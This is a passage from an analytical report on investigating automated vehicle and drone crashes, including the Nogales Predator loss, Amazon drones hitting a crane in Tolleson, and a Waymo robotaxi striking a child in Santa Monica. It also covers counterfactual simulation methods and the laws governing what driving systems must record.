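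The air traffic controllers didn't know the route either. According to the NTSB's letter to the FAA, CBP routinely changed it without telling them and had done so for this flight. The controllers assumed the drone would fly home, as it had after earlier lost links. Their supervisor expected to hear within about 45 minutes that it had landed, and when no call came he didn't know what to do. The pilot couldn't tell them where it was, and they didn't learn its location for nearly three hours.

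The manager of the control centre later explained that he hadn't considered the crash an aircraft accident because nobody had boarded the aircraft. The official definitions at the time did require somebody to board, and the NTSB said they needed updating.

### The checklist and what lay behind it

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist when he switched consoles, which shut off the fuel, and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. It also listed further factors: repeated, unresolved console freezes, inadequate maintenance procedures by General Atomics, and CBP's inadequate surveillance of the programme.

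The pilot's own mistake was clear. He did not follow the checklist, which was at the console and would have kept the engine running. CBP's procedures also called for the technician to act as co-pilot during a switch, but he did not, although he was in the room. The pilot hurried even though the emergency allowed some time. The first console had frozen, but the engine was running normally until he changed consoles.

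His training makes the mistake less surprising. He had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours and the Predator B for only 27, and the older model's console has no matching condition lever. His records listed no specific training on switching consoles, and he had missed five training items, including handovers in the air. A CBP official, himself still in training, had approved him verbally on condition that an instructor was physically present. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative responsible for the normal approval refused it because the pilot's training was incomplete.

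The probable cause and its factors leave out the design of the lever, even though the NTSB's first recommendation to CBP was to have General Atomics modify the system so that nobody could shut down the engine inadvertently. In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew flying a very similar General Atomics drone had made nearly the same mistake, cutting off its fuel after switching operating positions, but they restarted the engine. A console that could not take control until its levers matched would have protected even a pilot who forgot the checklist. Such a change was proposed after the Nogales crash, but 18 months later CBP and General Atomics still hadn't given investigators the details they needed to judge it.

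The freezes were a maintenance failure. A log in the station listed 16 freezes since 12 December 2005, with no supporting data on their causes. The recommendation letters give a figure of nine, which covers only the three months before the crash. CBP and General Atomics had come to treat the freezes as routine and restarted the equipment each time. Swapping the processor cards before take-off may have moved the fault to the backup console. CBP had another freeze in November 2006, on a new Predator B.

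CBP was poorly placed to notice these problems. Because its drone was a government aircraft, the FAA had limited authority over it, and CBP had to act as its own regulator. The staff who oversaw General Atomics's maintenance lacked the engineering and maintenance expertise to judge that work. The telemetry doesn't record the decisions about the training, the lever or the unsolved freezes, just as the data from the Tempe crash doesn't record Uber's earlier decision to remove the second employee.

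### The conversations nobody recorded

The Predator's control station had no equivalent of an airliner's cockpit voice recorder, which would have captured a dispute like the one over who decided to cut the link. Air traffic control recorded its radio exchanges with the pilot, but once the search began he and the controllers used the telephone, and nobody recorded those calls. The NTSB said this hampered its investigation because it couldn't judge how well the people involved had communicated.

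The NTSB recommended that the FAA and CBP require operators to record and retain all conversations between drone pilots, air traffic controllers and support staff, including telephone calls. It made no separate recommendation in either letter about keeping telemetry or console data, perhaps because those records had survived.

In an October 2007 letter, the NTSB praised CBP for reviewing its programme and writing new policies, procedures and training. The FAA wrote to the NTSB that it now required drone operators to report irregularities such as console freezes. Neither letter mentions progress on recording conversations, so a reviewer of a later crash should ask early for any voice recording from the control station, but shouldn't assume that one exists.

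### Tolleson, 2025: two delivery drones and one crane

A more recent civil case also centered on a route that people had cleared beforehand. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Both batteries caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent website's copy of the official findings on the first drone, gives a planned altitude of about 200 feet. Amazon's ground crews made rooftop scans for obstructions each morning and around midday. The times below for the second drone come from NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

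| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's crews scan the area and find nothing in the way |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers put up the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop at about 200 feet, 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | It starts to drop from about 200 feet |
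| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |

FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that it is unclear whether the second drone descended before or after it hit the crane. The drone was flying east and its last recorded position was beyond the crane, so the descent was probably its fall after the impact. The crane operator estimated that both drones hit at 150 to 165 feet, somewhat lower than the flight data suggest.

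CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* reports that Amazon told reporters its own review had found no issue with the drones or their technology, and that it had added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. If the drones flew as planned, the weak point was a schedule that left hours between scans, although workers could put up a crane in half an hour. But Amazon's defence of the technology is hard to accept in full. The MK30 is designed to make a contingency landing when it encounters an unexpected obstacle, according to FLYING, yet two of them flew into a crane that had been standing for nearly two hours.

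The second departure deserves more attention than the first because it came more than seven minutes after the first drone's data had stopped, on a route that led to the same crane. The findings don't establish whether anyone at Amazon had noticed the loss of data, whether a person or a computer released the second drone, or whether anyone could have called it back during the 99 seconds before it began to fall. They also give no probable cause. The flight data show where both drones went, but assigning responsibility for the second crash would require Amazon's dispatch log and any alerts its staff received after 09:49.

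## Santa Monica, 2026: comparing a Waymo robotaxi with a simulated driver

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl as she ran across a street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), which Blad dates to 28 January, that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

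Investigators can check the Waymo's speed against its log, but there is no log for the 14 mph impact because it occurred only in a simulation.

### The collision on 24th Street

NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the best account of the scene. At about 8:30 a.m., in clear weather, the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. On its left, five southbound vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, went round to its front and ran through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. She had crossed most of the robotaxi's width when it hit her near its front right headlight.

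The child fell, then walked to the kerb, and the car stopped almost immediately. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that fire department responders checked and released her.

The NTSB gives an approach speed of 17 mph but no impact speed. The impact speed of under 6 mph comes from Waymo's statement. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, in the copy on Platform Aeronaut, lists 6 mph without specifying when the car was moving at that speed. The NTSB should be able to check the approach and impact speeds, since it has video from the car and from a school surveillance camera.

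Two federal agencies opened investigations into the crash. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), on 28 January, covering about 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to the speed limits and how it behaved after the impact. The NTSB is looking for the probable cause, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page, last updated in April 2026, lists the case as ongoing. NHTSA's inquiry was probably still open in November, when The Straits Times mentioned it without reporting an outcome.

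Five days after the crash, NHTSA reported that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB says she emerged from a line of vehicles at a stop sign. The NTSB's account is probably more accurate because it is later and draws on video. A simulation of the crash needs the correct position of the stopped vehicles, since that determines when a driver could first see her.

### Putting another driver in the car

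A counterfactual replay of this crash would go roughly like this:

1. Reconstruct the scene. Engineers work out where the road edges, the stopped vehicles, the girl and the robotaxi were at each instant.
2. Fix the other parties' movements. The girl follows her recorded path at her recorded speed, whatever the simulated car does.
3. Replace the driver. The car starts in the same place at 17 mph, but a model of a human driver (the reference model) decides when to brake and how hard.
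4. Run the simulation forward until the car stops, misses her or hits her.
5. Compare the simulated impact speed with the real one.

At the third step, Waymo replaced the driver with a model of a person, whereas Uber used newer software in its rerun of the Tempe crash.

Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, applied the same steps to 143 Chinese crashes between passenger cars, focusing on rear-end collisions. Baidu's Apollo driving software took over the rear car, while the car in front followed a predetermined path. Zhou estimated the original speeds from video by dividing the distance between two reference points by the time the car took to pass them (the number of frames times the time per frame).

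An investigator could use that method on the school's camera. If the camera records 30 frames a second and the robotaxi takes ten frames to cover 2.5 metres, its speed is 7.5 metres a second, or about 17 mph. Counting eleven frames by mistake would lower the estimate to about 15 mph. Measuring over a longer stretch of road reduces the error.

Zhou went beyond one replay per crash, varying the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and how hard the front car braked to produce 60,480 scenarios. A search method then found 84 percent of the dangerous ones, a figure that measures the search method rather than Apollo's driving. Waymo, by contrast, published one simulated result for Santa Monica, without giving a range.

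### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's statement doesn't name its model, but the description closely fits NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on"). Victor (2021), a set of Waymo slides, describes NIEON as an attentive driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced two peer-reviewed papers on comparing its cars with human drivers. One describes how the company models the timing of a driver's response to an imminent crash.

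The approach assumes that a driver begins to respond when the scene stops matching what they expect. A driver passing a queue of cars, for example, expects them to stay where they are and is surprised when a child's head appears beyond a bumper. The modellers fitted the response times to those of unimpaired drivers who had their eyes on the road.

Modellers fit a model by adjusting it until it matches cases they already have, and validate it by testing its predictions on cases they haven't used. For Santa Monica, the most useful validation would involve drivers at low speed who suddenly meet a child running out from behind a stopped vehicle. Waymo's statement cites no such test. Peer reviewers found the published method sound enough to print, but they did not review how Waymo applied it to this crash in the five days afterwards.

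NIEON sets a demanding standard for reaction time. The simulated driver never looks away from the danger, so it reacts faster than most real drivers, who also look at mirrors, phones and children in the back seat. But Waymo's comparison assumes the simulated driver would not have slowed down beforehand.

### A quarter of a second

Some school physics shows how much separates the robotaxi from the simulated driver. If a car brakes steadily, its speed falls according to

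v² = v₀² − 2ad

where v₀ is the speed before braking, v the speed at impact, a the braking rate and d the distance over which it brakes. Take 8 m/s² for the braking rate, which is a hard stop on a dry road. The approach speed of 17 mph is 7.6 m/s.

- To hit the girl at 14 mph (6.3 m/s), the car must brake for (57.8 − 39.2) ÷ 16, or about 1.2 metres.
- To hit her at 6 mph (2.7 m/s), it must brake for (57.8 − 7.2) ÷ 16, or about 3.2 metres.

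The robotaxi therefore braked over an extra 2 metres, a distance it covered in about 0.26 seconds at 17 mph. If both drivers brake equally hard, braking a quarter of a second sooner accounts for the whole difference in Waymo's comparison. With gentler braking of 6 m/s², the time difference is 0.35 seconds.

The difference in speed mattered a lot to the girl, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

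The simulated result depends heavily on the reaction time, though. Waymo hasn't published how far away the car was when she came into view, so suppose it was 8.8 metres from the point of impact. At that distance, a driver who takes one second to start braking hits her at 14 mph. Only the reaction time varies in the table.

| Time before braking (seconds) | Impact speed (mph) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | None; the car stops 0.6 metres short |
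| 0.7 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 16 |
| 1.2 | 17; the driver hasn't begun to brake |

On these assumptions, the robotaxi started braking after 0.74 seconds. Moving the point where she came into view would change all the times in the table, but not the differences between them. At 17 mph, with braking at 8 m/s², a driver who just manages to stop always starts braking less than half a second before one who hits her at full speed.

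People's reaction times differ by more than that, so a single figure of 14 mph doesn't show how much the outcome could vary between drivers. Three attentive drivers might need 0.65, 1.0 and 1.35 seconds to react. The first would stop in time, the second would hit her at 14 mph and the third would hit her at 17. Their average impact speed would be about 10 mph, lower than the second driver's 14 because the first doesn't hit her at all. Waymo could have published the share of simulated drivers who missed her, which would have been more informative than one speed.

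The comparison is still fair to people on reaction time, because Waymo seems to have chosen a simulated driver who reacts quickly. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react, which is not unusual for someone who isn't expecting trouble, would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

The comparison also depends on the girl's movement. The simulated car brakes later, so it would have reached her path about 0.18 seconds sooner than the real car. If she was running at 3 metres a second, she would have been half a metre less far across, and the simulated car would have hit her closer to the middle of its bonnet. The real car hit her near its right-hand corner. If it had arrived a few tenths of a second later, it might have missed her altogether, so early braking also helps by giving a running child time to get clear.

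### Choosing a different careful driver

UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane-keeping on motorways, also uses a reference driver, a "careful and competent" human. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn that standard into a rule for attributing crashes. A collision counts against the ADS only if the reference driver would have avoided it in the same encounter.

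The researchers started from recordings of urban traffic and trained a simulated road user to provoke collisions with an automated driving system. They then tested whether three reference models, which differ mainly in how quickly and how hard they brake, would have avoided each collision. The regulation's own model would have avoided 88.7 percent of the collisions, a Japanese model 79.7 percent, and the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model 97.1 percent.

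All three models would have avoided 73.8 percent of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2 percent. In the remaining 24 percent, whether the ADS was to blame depended on which careful-driver model the reviewer picked. Xiao and colleagues treat the disagreement as a check on their main result, which is reasonable for testing software. The disagreement would be much harder to accept in a dispute over a single crash, where the company being blamed might also choose the model.

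The share that the regulation's model would have avoided also depends on the setting, and it fell to 57.5 percent on recordings from German roundabouts. The reference drivers respond only by braking along their path, which resolves fewer conflicts when vehicles approach on a curve.

This rule would clear the robotaxi in the Santa Monica collision, because Waymo's reference driver also hits the girl. But in the table above, a reference driver about a third of a second quicker stops in time, and the collision would then count against the robotaxi. The rule also disadvantages Waymo in one respect, because it ignores impact speed. The robotaxi hit the girl at 6 mph, and the reference driver would have hit her at 14 mph.

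### Was 17 mph slow enough?

Both drivers in Waymo's comparison approach at 17 mph, so the comparison can't show whether 17 mph was the right speed beside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's question about appropriate caution is largely about that speed.

Repeating the same arithmetic with lower approach speeds gives an idea of how much speed mattered. The girl still comes into view 8.8 metres away, and the robotaxi still brakes after 0.74 seconds and the human after one second.

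| Approach speed (mph) | Robotaxi's impact speed (mph) | Attentive human's impact speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 14 |
| 16 | Stops short | 11 |
| 15 | Stops short | 8 |
| 14 | Stops short | Stops about 5 cm short |

At 15 mph, the robotaxi would have stopped about a metre from her path. A human driver with slower reactions, approaching at 14 mph, would also have stopped, which is a better result than the robotaxi's. That 14 mph figure becomes roughly 13 mph if the human's reaction time is half a second, and roughly 15 mph if it is a second and a half. The calculation is simplified, and real brakes need a moment to reach full force. But it suggests that approaching 3 mph slower would have helped at least as much as the robotaxi's quicker reaction did, and the published comparison leaves out the effect of a slower approach.

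The car may well have been within the speed limit. According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of one with a 15 mph limit. If the car left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph, it had around 30 feet before it began to brake, enough to reach 17 mph with gentle acceleration. It could equally have left that zone at slightly over 15 mph. The car's speed log would show which happened, but neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published it.

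Driving at a legal speed isn't always careful. There were other children and a crossing guard nearby, a line of vehicles hid part of the road, and the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school. A driver who thought about it would expect a child to come out from between those vehicles. Slowing down would also have caused little delay, since driving 100 metres takes less than three seconds longer at 14 mph than at 17 mph.

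Waymo could fairly reply that almost any speed looks too high once a child has run out, and that 17 mph is already well under 25 mph. The best way to assess that reply would be to check how fast people drive on the same street. The school's camera may have recorded hundreds of them passing the drop-off queue. If the careful ones pass at 12 mph, Waymo's simulated driver should start at that speed, but if they pass at 22 mph, Waymo's comparison understated its car's advantage.

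In its information request, which Waymo reproduces in its reply, NHTSA also asks what led to the car's speed, including how Waymo maps school zones and determines the speed limit in each, how often each car has driven through one, and how the cars detect children and groups of children. If the software wasn't designed to slow for a queue outside a school, the car was going 17 mph because of what Waymo's engineers decided, or failed to decide, long before that Friday.

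### Changing the approach in a recording

Simulating a slower approach is harder than simulating quicker braking. With quicker braking, the simulation departs from the record only for the last second or so, which gives the running girl little time to respond to the change. A slower approach has to start several seconds earlier, at the corner of Pearl Street, and in that time she might have noticed the car, waited for it, or crossed safely before it came. The table above avoids this problem by assuming she appears at the same distance from the car whatever its speed, which is fair for comparing speeds but isn't a prediction of what would have happened.

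Engineers have begun to use video world models for this kind of question. A world model is an AI system that generates the footage a car's camera would record next, given the footage so far and a planned path. Engineers usually give the model the recording up to the point of interest and a new action, such as braking earlier, and treat the resulting video as what would have happened. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that this method is wrong, because the model generates the video without the rest of the recording, which shows what was about to happen.

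In Santa Monica, that would mean giving the model footage of a queue of cars with nobody in the road. If a child runs out on one such approach in a thousand, a model that reproduced real traffic frequencies exactly would leave the girl out of 999 videos in a thousand, and the slower car would pass safely in nearly all of them. Those videos would be useless because the girl is known to have run out.

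Zhang and colleagues express the difference as two probabilities. The usual method estimates

P(video, given the earlier footage and the new action)

while a true counterfactual needs

P(video under the new action, given the earlier footage and what was later recorded).

The engineer uses the later footage to identify which of the many possible situations the car was in, a step philosophers and statisticians call abduction. The engineer then changes the action and predicts the outcome in that same situation.

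Measuring the error requires knowing what would have happened after a different action, which can't be observed on a real road because each crash happens only once. The study therefore used CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same world twice with different actions. It tested two different types of world model, and the direct predictions of both failed to match what happened in the simulator. In one case, a red car that should have come out of a side street was missing from the prediction.

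Their remedy is to turn the later footage into coloured points in three dimensions, work out how those points would look from the camera's new position, and use the world model to fill in only what the original camera did not record. This recovered much more of the missing events with both models, without any retraining. But the other vehicles in their test followed predetermined paths, so the method covers only a second or so after the change. It would suit a question about earlier braking on 24th Street better than one about a slower approach from the corner. No method could recover the girl's movements behind the Suburban from the robotaxi's footage if its cameras never recorded her there, although the school's camera might have.

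Zhang and colleagues mention that Waymo has demonstrated a model that replays a recorded drive along a different route. No public evidence suggests that Waymo used such a model to get the 14 mph figure.

### Software that doesn't repeat itself

A reviewer could also replace the human driver in the comparison with the robotaxi's own software, to test how it would have done at 15 mph. The software may produce slightly different outputs from identical input.

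One cause is rounding. Computers store most decimal numbers inexactly, so the order in which they add them can change the last digit of the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A driving computer does many sums in parallel, and they may finish in a different order each time. Another cause is timing. If a camera image reaches the next program a few milliseconds late, the software may have to plan without it and use it in the following cycle.

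A difference in the last digit would usually go unnoticed. But if the software braked once its confidence that it saw a person passed 50 percent, and checked ten times a second, that difference could put the confidence just above the threshold in one run and just below it in another, delaying the braking by a tenth of a second. By the same arithmetic as before, braking a tenth of a second later at Santa Monica would have raised the impact speed from 6 mph to about 10, while braking a tenth of a second sooner would have stopped the car in time.

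A reviewer should first rerun the original software version on the original recording many times to see how often it reproduces the real impact speed. If the results of 100 reruns range from a full stop to a 10 mph impact, a single rerun at a lower approach speed proves very little, and the reviewer should instead compare many reruns at each approach speed. The real 6 mph impact was also a single run, so it shows what the car did that morning, but not necessarily what the same software would do every time a child ran out in the same way.

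### Looking for intent in a trace

Nobody has suggested that the robotaxi hit the girl deliberately. Courts treat deliberate, careless and unlucky acts differently, and some researchers want to measure the difference from recorded behaviour. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes two quantities for this. Both rely on a model that specifies the probability of each possible next situation after each action.

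"Agency" measures how far the system's choices could affect the chance of an outcome. In outline, it is the highest chance the system could have produced minus the lowest. The "intention quotient" then places what the system did on that scale:

(actual chance − lowest chance) ÷ (highest chance − lowest chance)

Suppose the best possible driving leaves a 5 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian and the worst possible driving an 85 percent chance. The car's agency is the difference, 80 percentage points, and its score is the fraction of that range by which its choices raised the risk above the minimum. A car whose choices led to a 9 percent chance scores 0.05, which looks like an accident, while one that reached 81 percent scores 0.95, which looks deliberate. Where a single recording gives too little evidence, Cano Córdoba also analyses counterfactual variations of the scene. The thesis applies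 the method to a recorded trace and compares agents with different strategies.

How much agency the robotaxi had over whether it hit the girl depends heavily on where the trace begins. Once she was in front of the car, it had little, because braking as hard as possible could soften the impact but perhaps not prevent it. A trace that starts at the corner of Pearl Street also includes the car's choice of speed, which gave it much more agency over the outcome. Waymo's comparison with a human driver starts late, like the shorter trace.

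A low intention quotient wouldn't clear Waymo of carelessness. A car that drives past schools slightly too fast would score close to zero on almost every trip because it isn't trying to hit anyone.

### Who can check the sum

Waymo owns the car, the log, the reference model and the simulation, and it published the favourable result on the day NHTSA opened its inquiry. The rough calculation above nevertheless shows that the result is plausible, and outsiders can at least study the method in the published papers.

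Outsiders don't have the data to redo the basic calculation. They would need four numbers, none of which seems like much of a trade secret: how far away the car was when the girl came into view, how long the car took to start braking, the reaction time Waymo assumed for the simulated driver, and how hard each of them braked.

NHTSA asked for far more, including video and the car's planned paths starting 30 seconds before the collision, as it had in its school-bus inquiry. That period should cover the approach as well as the braking. NHTSA also asked for every relevant simulation and analysis, including drafts, with the measures Waymo used and the names of the teams responsible. The drafts could show whether Waymo tried other reaction times or approach speeds before settling on 14 mph. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these requests but appears to omit the answers.

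## What the law requires to be recorded and whom it holds responsible

NHTSA could demand video and planned paths from Waymo after the Santa Monica collision because it had opened an investigation. Until an agency opens one, a company has to keep only what a statute, a permit or an approval rule requires. Most of these rules cover how hard a car crashed or whether the driver or the automated system was in control, and very few cover remote staff who answer a car's request for guidance.

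The table shows the law as of late 2026. The UN regulations bind only the countries that apply them, which include EU members, Britain and Japan but not the United States or China.

| Rule | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | EDRs, where a carmaker fits one | In force |
| UN Regulation 160 | EDRs in cars and vans | In force |
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane-keeping, with a DSSAD | In force |
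| EU rules on fully automated vehicles | Driverless vehicles, including their records | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving in general | Text agreed, not in force |
| China's GB 44497 | Data recording for automated driving | In force |
| China's GB 44721 | Safety of Level 3 and 4 systems | Starts in July 2027 |
| Germany's Road Traffic Act | Driverless vehicles and their supervisors | In force |
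| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Self-driving vehicles and their companies | Main scheme due in late 2027 |
| California's vehicle code and DMV rules | Testing and commercial service | In force |

### What a crash recorder keeps

UN Regulation 160 requires an EDR to save the last five seconds of speed, accelerator position and braking, at two readings a second. It also saves the change of speed in the crash, seat-belt use and the timing of the airbags. Any of these events triggers a recording:

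- The car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.
- An airbag or another single-use restraint goes off.
- A device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, goes off.

Emergency braking alone doesn't meet the speed threshold. A change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds requires a deceleration of about 15 m/s², and braking with ordinary tyres on a dry road achieves about two thirds of that. Hitting a pedestrian may not meet the threshold either. If a 2,000 kg car hits a 70 kg person at 64 km/h (40 mph) and carries them along, the impact slows the car by about 2.2 km/h. An EDR can therefore fail to record a fatal crash if no airbag or pop-up bonnet deploys.

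A later event can overwrite an earlier one unless an airbag deployment has locked the record. Under the EU regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the record excludes the vehicle's identification number, location, driver information, and the date and time. This protects the driver's privacy, but someone who has only the file can't tell which crash it describes.

In the United States, Part 563 doesn't require carmakers to fit an EDR, but it specifies what one must record if they do. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the required pre-crash record from five seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, starting in September 2027 for most new vehicles. The longer record would have been useful in Katy, where Michael Butler held the accelerator down for about six seconds, because a five-second record would show only a pedal at 100 percent and miss the moments before he pressed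 it.

Under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder (EDR) belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations.

### What the DSSAD keeps

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that drive on motorways while the driver does something else. She must take over when the car tells her to, so the DSSAD has to make an entry when any of these things happens:

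- The system switches on or off, including when the driver overrides it with the wheel or pedals.
- The car asks the driver to take over.
- The car reduces or suppresses the driver's input.
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends.
- The car detects a collision, or the EDR receives its trigger.
- The car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, meaning a safe stop.
- The system or the vehicle suffers a severe failure.
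- The car changes lane shortly before an emergency or a collision.

Each entry carries a label, a reason where one applies, the date, the time and the software version. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. The UN recommends room for 2,500 entries, which it equates to six months of use. The data must survive a standard crash test, and an examiner must be able to read it through the car's diagnostic port. The regulation lets national law decide who may read the data.

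Carmakers found that last point awkward. Their international association, OICA, pointed out in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that Regulation 157 has no common rules on data availability, access and retrieval, and that some countries wanted extra data such as location. Germany's Road Traffic Act, for example, requires Level 3 cars to store position as well as time at each change of control.

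The timestamps only have to be accurate to within a second. That is precise enough to show that a driver ignored a takeover request for ten seconds, but much too coarse for the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where the robotaxi stood still for a twentieth of a second before it dragged the woman. A DSSAD could list the stop and the pullover in the right order without showing that almost no time separated them.

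These limits partly reflect the recorder's purpose. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, agreed in 2022 that the DSSAD's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the ADS had control. According to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, GRVA accepted that people could also use the data to settle liability but did not make that a primary goal.

### The EU's entries for remote staff

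The EU has gone further for vehicles with no driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires an entry each time the ADS sends a request to a "remote intervention operator" and each time the operator sends a request or an input. Every entry includes the vehicle's GPS position. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dealt mostly with automated parking and left these duties unchanged.

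The regulation forbids the remote operator to drive the vehicle. A person may drive it from outside only at up to 6 km/h (under 4 mph), with the vehicle in direct sight and no more than 10 metres away. These rules would have prohibited Tesla's remote driver in Austin, who hit a fence at 8 mph, from driving the vehicle.

The EU repeats the recommendation of 2,500 entries for six months, which suits a private car better than a robotaxi. Suppose a robotaxi makes 20 trips a day, switching its ADS on and off for each, and requests remote help five times. If each request and each reply is also an entry, it records 50 entries a day and fills the memory in 50 days. An investigator who arrives in the third month after an incident would no longer find the request and reply, unless a copy had been kept under national law or company policy.

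The regulation also requires carmakers to link the two recorders so that, after a crash, an examiner can download the ADS entries from the 30 seconds before the EDR's trigger together with the EDR data. In this download, each entry shows how long before the trigger it was recorded, but not the date or time. An examiner can therefore learn that a remote operator sent something eight seconds before impact without learning whose car it was.

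### The UN's new global rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted a general regulation on automated driving, in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries under the 1958 treaty recognise each other's approvals, while the 1998 treaty, which the United States, Canada and China use, has no such arrangement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles.

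In late 2026, neither version required companies to record anything new. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the 1958 version, Regulation 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The 1998 version takes longer because each country has to put it through its own rule-making, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

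The biggest addition to the record is detailed data from around the time of an incident. Guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs combines DSSAD-style entries with continuous data on the car's movement and sensors during a triggering event such as a collision. An April 2026 correction to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. GRVA revised the recording specifications again before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

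Fourteen seconds of images would have helped in several of the crashes in this report. In Santa Monica, seven seconds at 17 mph covers about 53 metres of the approach, enough to show the queue of cars and perhaps the crossing guard. In San Francisco, the images would show the Cruise car starting to drag the woman, but they would end nearly two seconds before the car came to rest.

The choice of trigger determines whether any of this detail is saved. A trigger could, for example, use time to collision, which the European Commission already uses in its safety requirements for fully automated vehicles. Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 10 metres from a cyclist and closing at 5 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. Such a trigger could save records of near misses as well as crashes.

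OICA and CLEPA, the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, wanted fewer recording triggers for lorries and buses. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argued that sudden deceleration is a poor sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for data that must last several months. Their concern about memory is reasonable, since recordings of ordinary hard stops may overwrite the recording of a crash. But without that trigger, a lorry that brakes hard and just misses a child would record much less data about the incident.

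The new rules are vague about remote assistance. They refer to remote activities 19 times but define only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, which summarises a request for proper definitions. Separate draft guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" to mean help with a decision while the ADS keeps driving. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a request to let the UN's expert group draft amendments to both versions of the rules, which could add the missing definitions.

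### Voluntary standards and China's rules

Engineers in the United States have written standards for these recorders, but companies have to follow them only if a law or contract adopts them. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), or J3197, sets the minimum data to record and a common format for events that meet a trigger threshold. Its stated reason is that, without a human driver, the ADS may be the only source of information about a collision. IEEE (2023), the electrical engineers' professional body, published standard 1616.1 for data storage in automated vehicles. It draws on the US rule for EDRs and on UN papers comparing EDRs with DSSADs.

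If every company used a common format, with the same names and units, an examiner could open a crash file without the manufacturer's help. Greentheonly had to work out Tesla's file structure before a jury could see what McGee's car had detected.

China's national standard GB 44497, published in 2024, made recording compulsory for new vehicle types from January 2026. It covers automated driving at Level 3 and above and, like the UN guidance, combines time-stamped entries with fuller data around collisions. GB 44721, a wider safety standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, takes effect in July 2027 for new types and July 2028 for all types, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is basing its domestic standards on the UN text, with more detailed requirements.

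### Would these records have saved the Austin exchange?

To fairly judge the Waymo agent's wrong "No" about the school bus, a reviewer needs the prompt, the reply and the images on the agent's screen. Neither Regulation 157 nor the EU regulation applied in Texas, but it is useful to check whether their lists of what must be recorded include these three items.

| Required entry | UN 157 | EU | What it would preserve of the exchange |
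|---|---|---|---|
| ADS switched on or off | Yes | Yes | Nothing; it shows only that the ADS was driving |
| Request for a driver to take over | Yes | No | Nothing; the car wanted information, not a driver |
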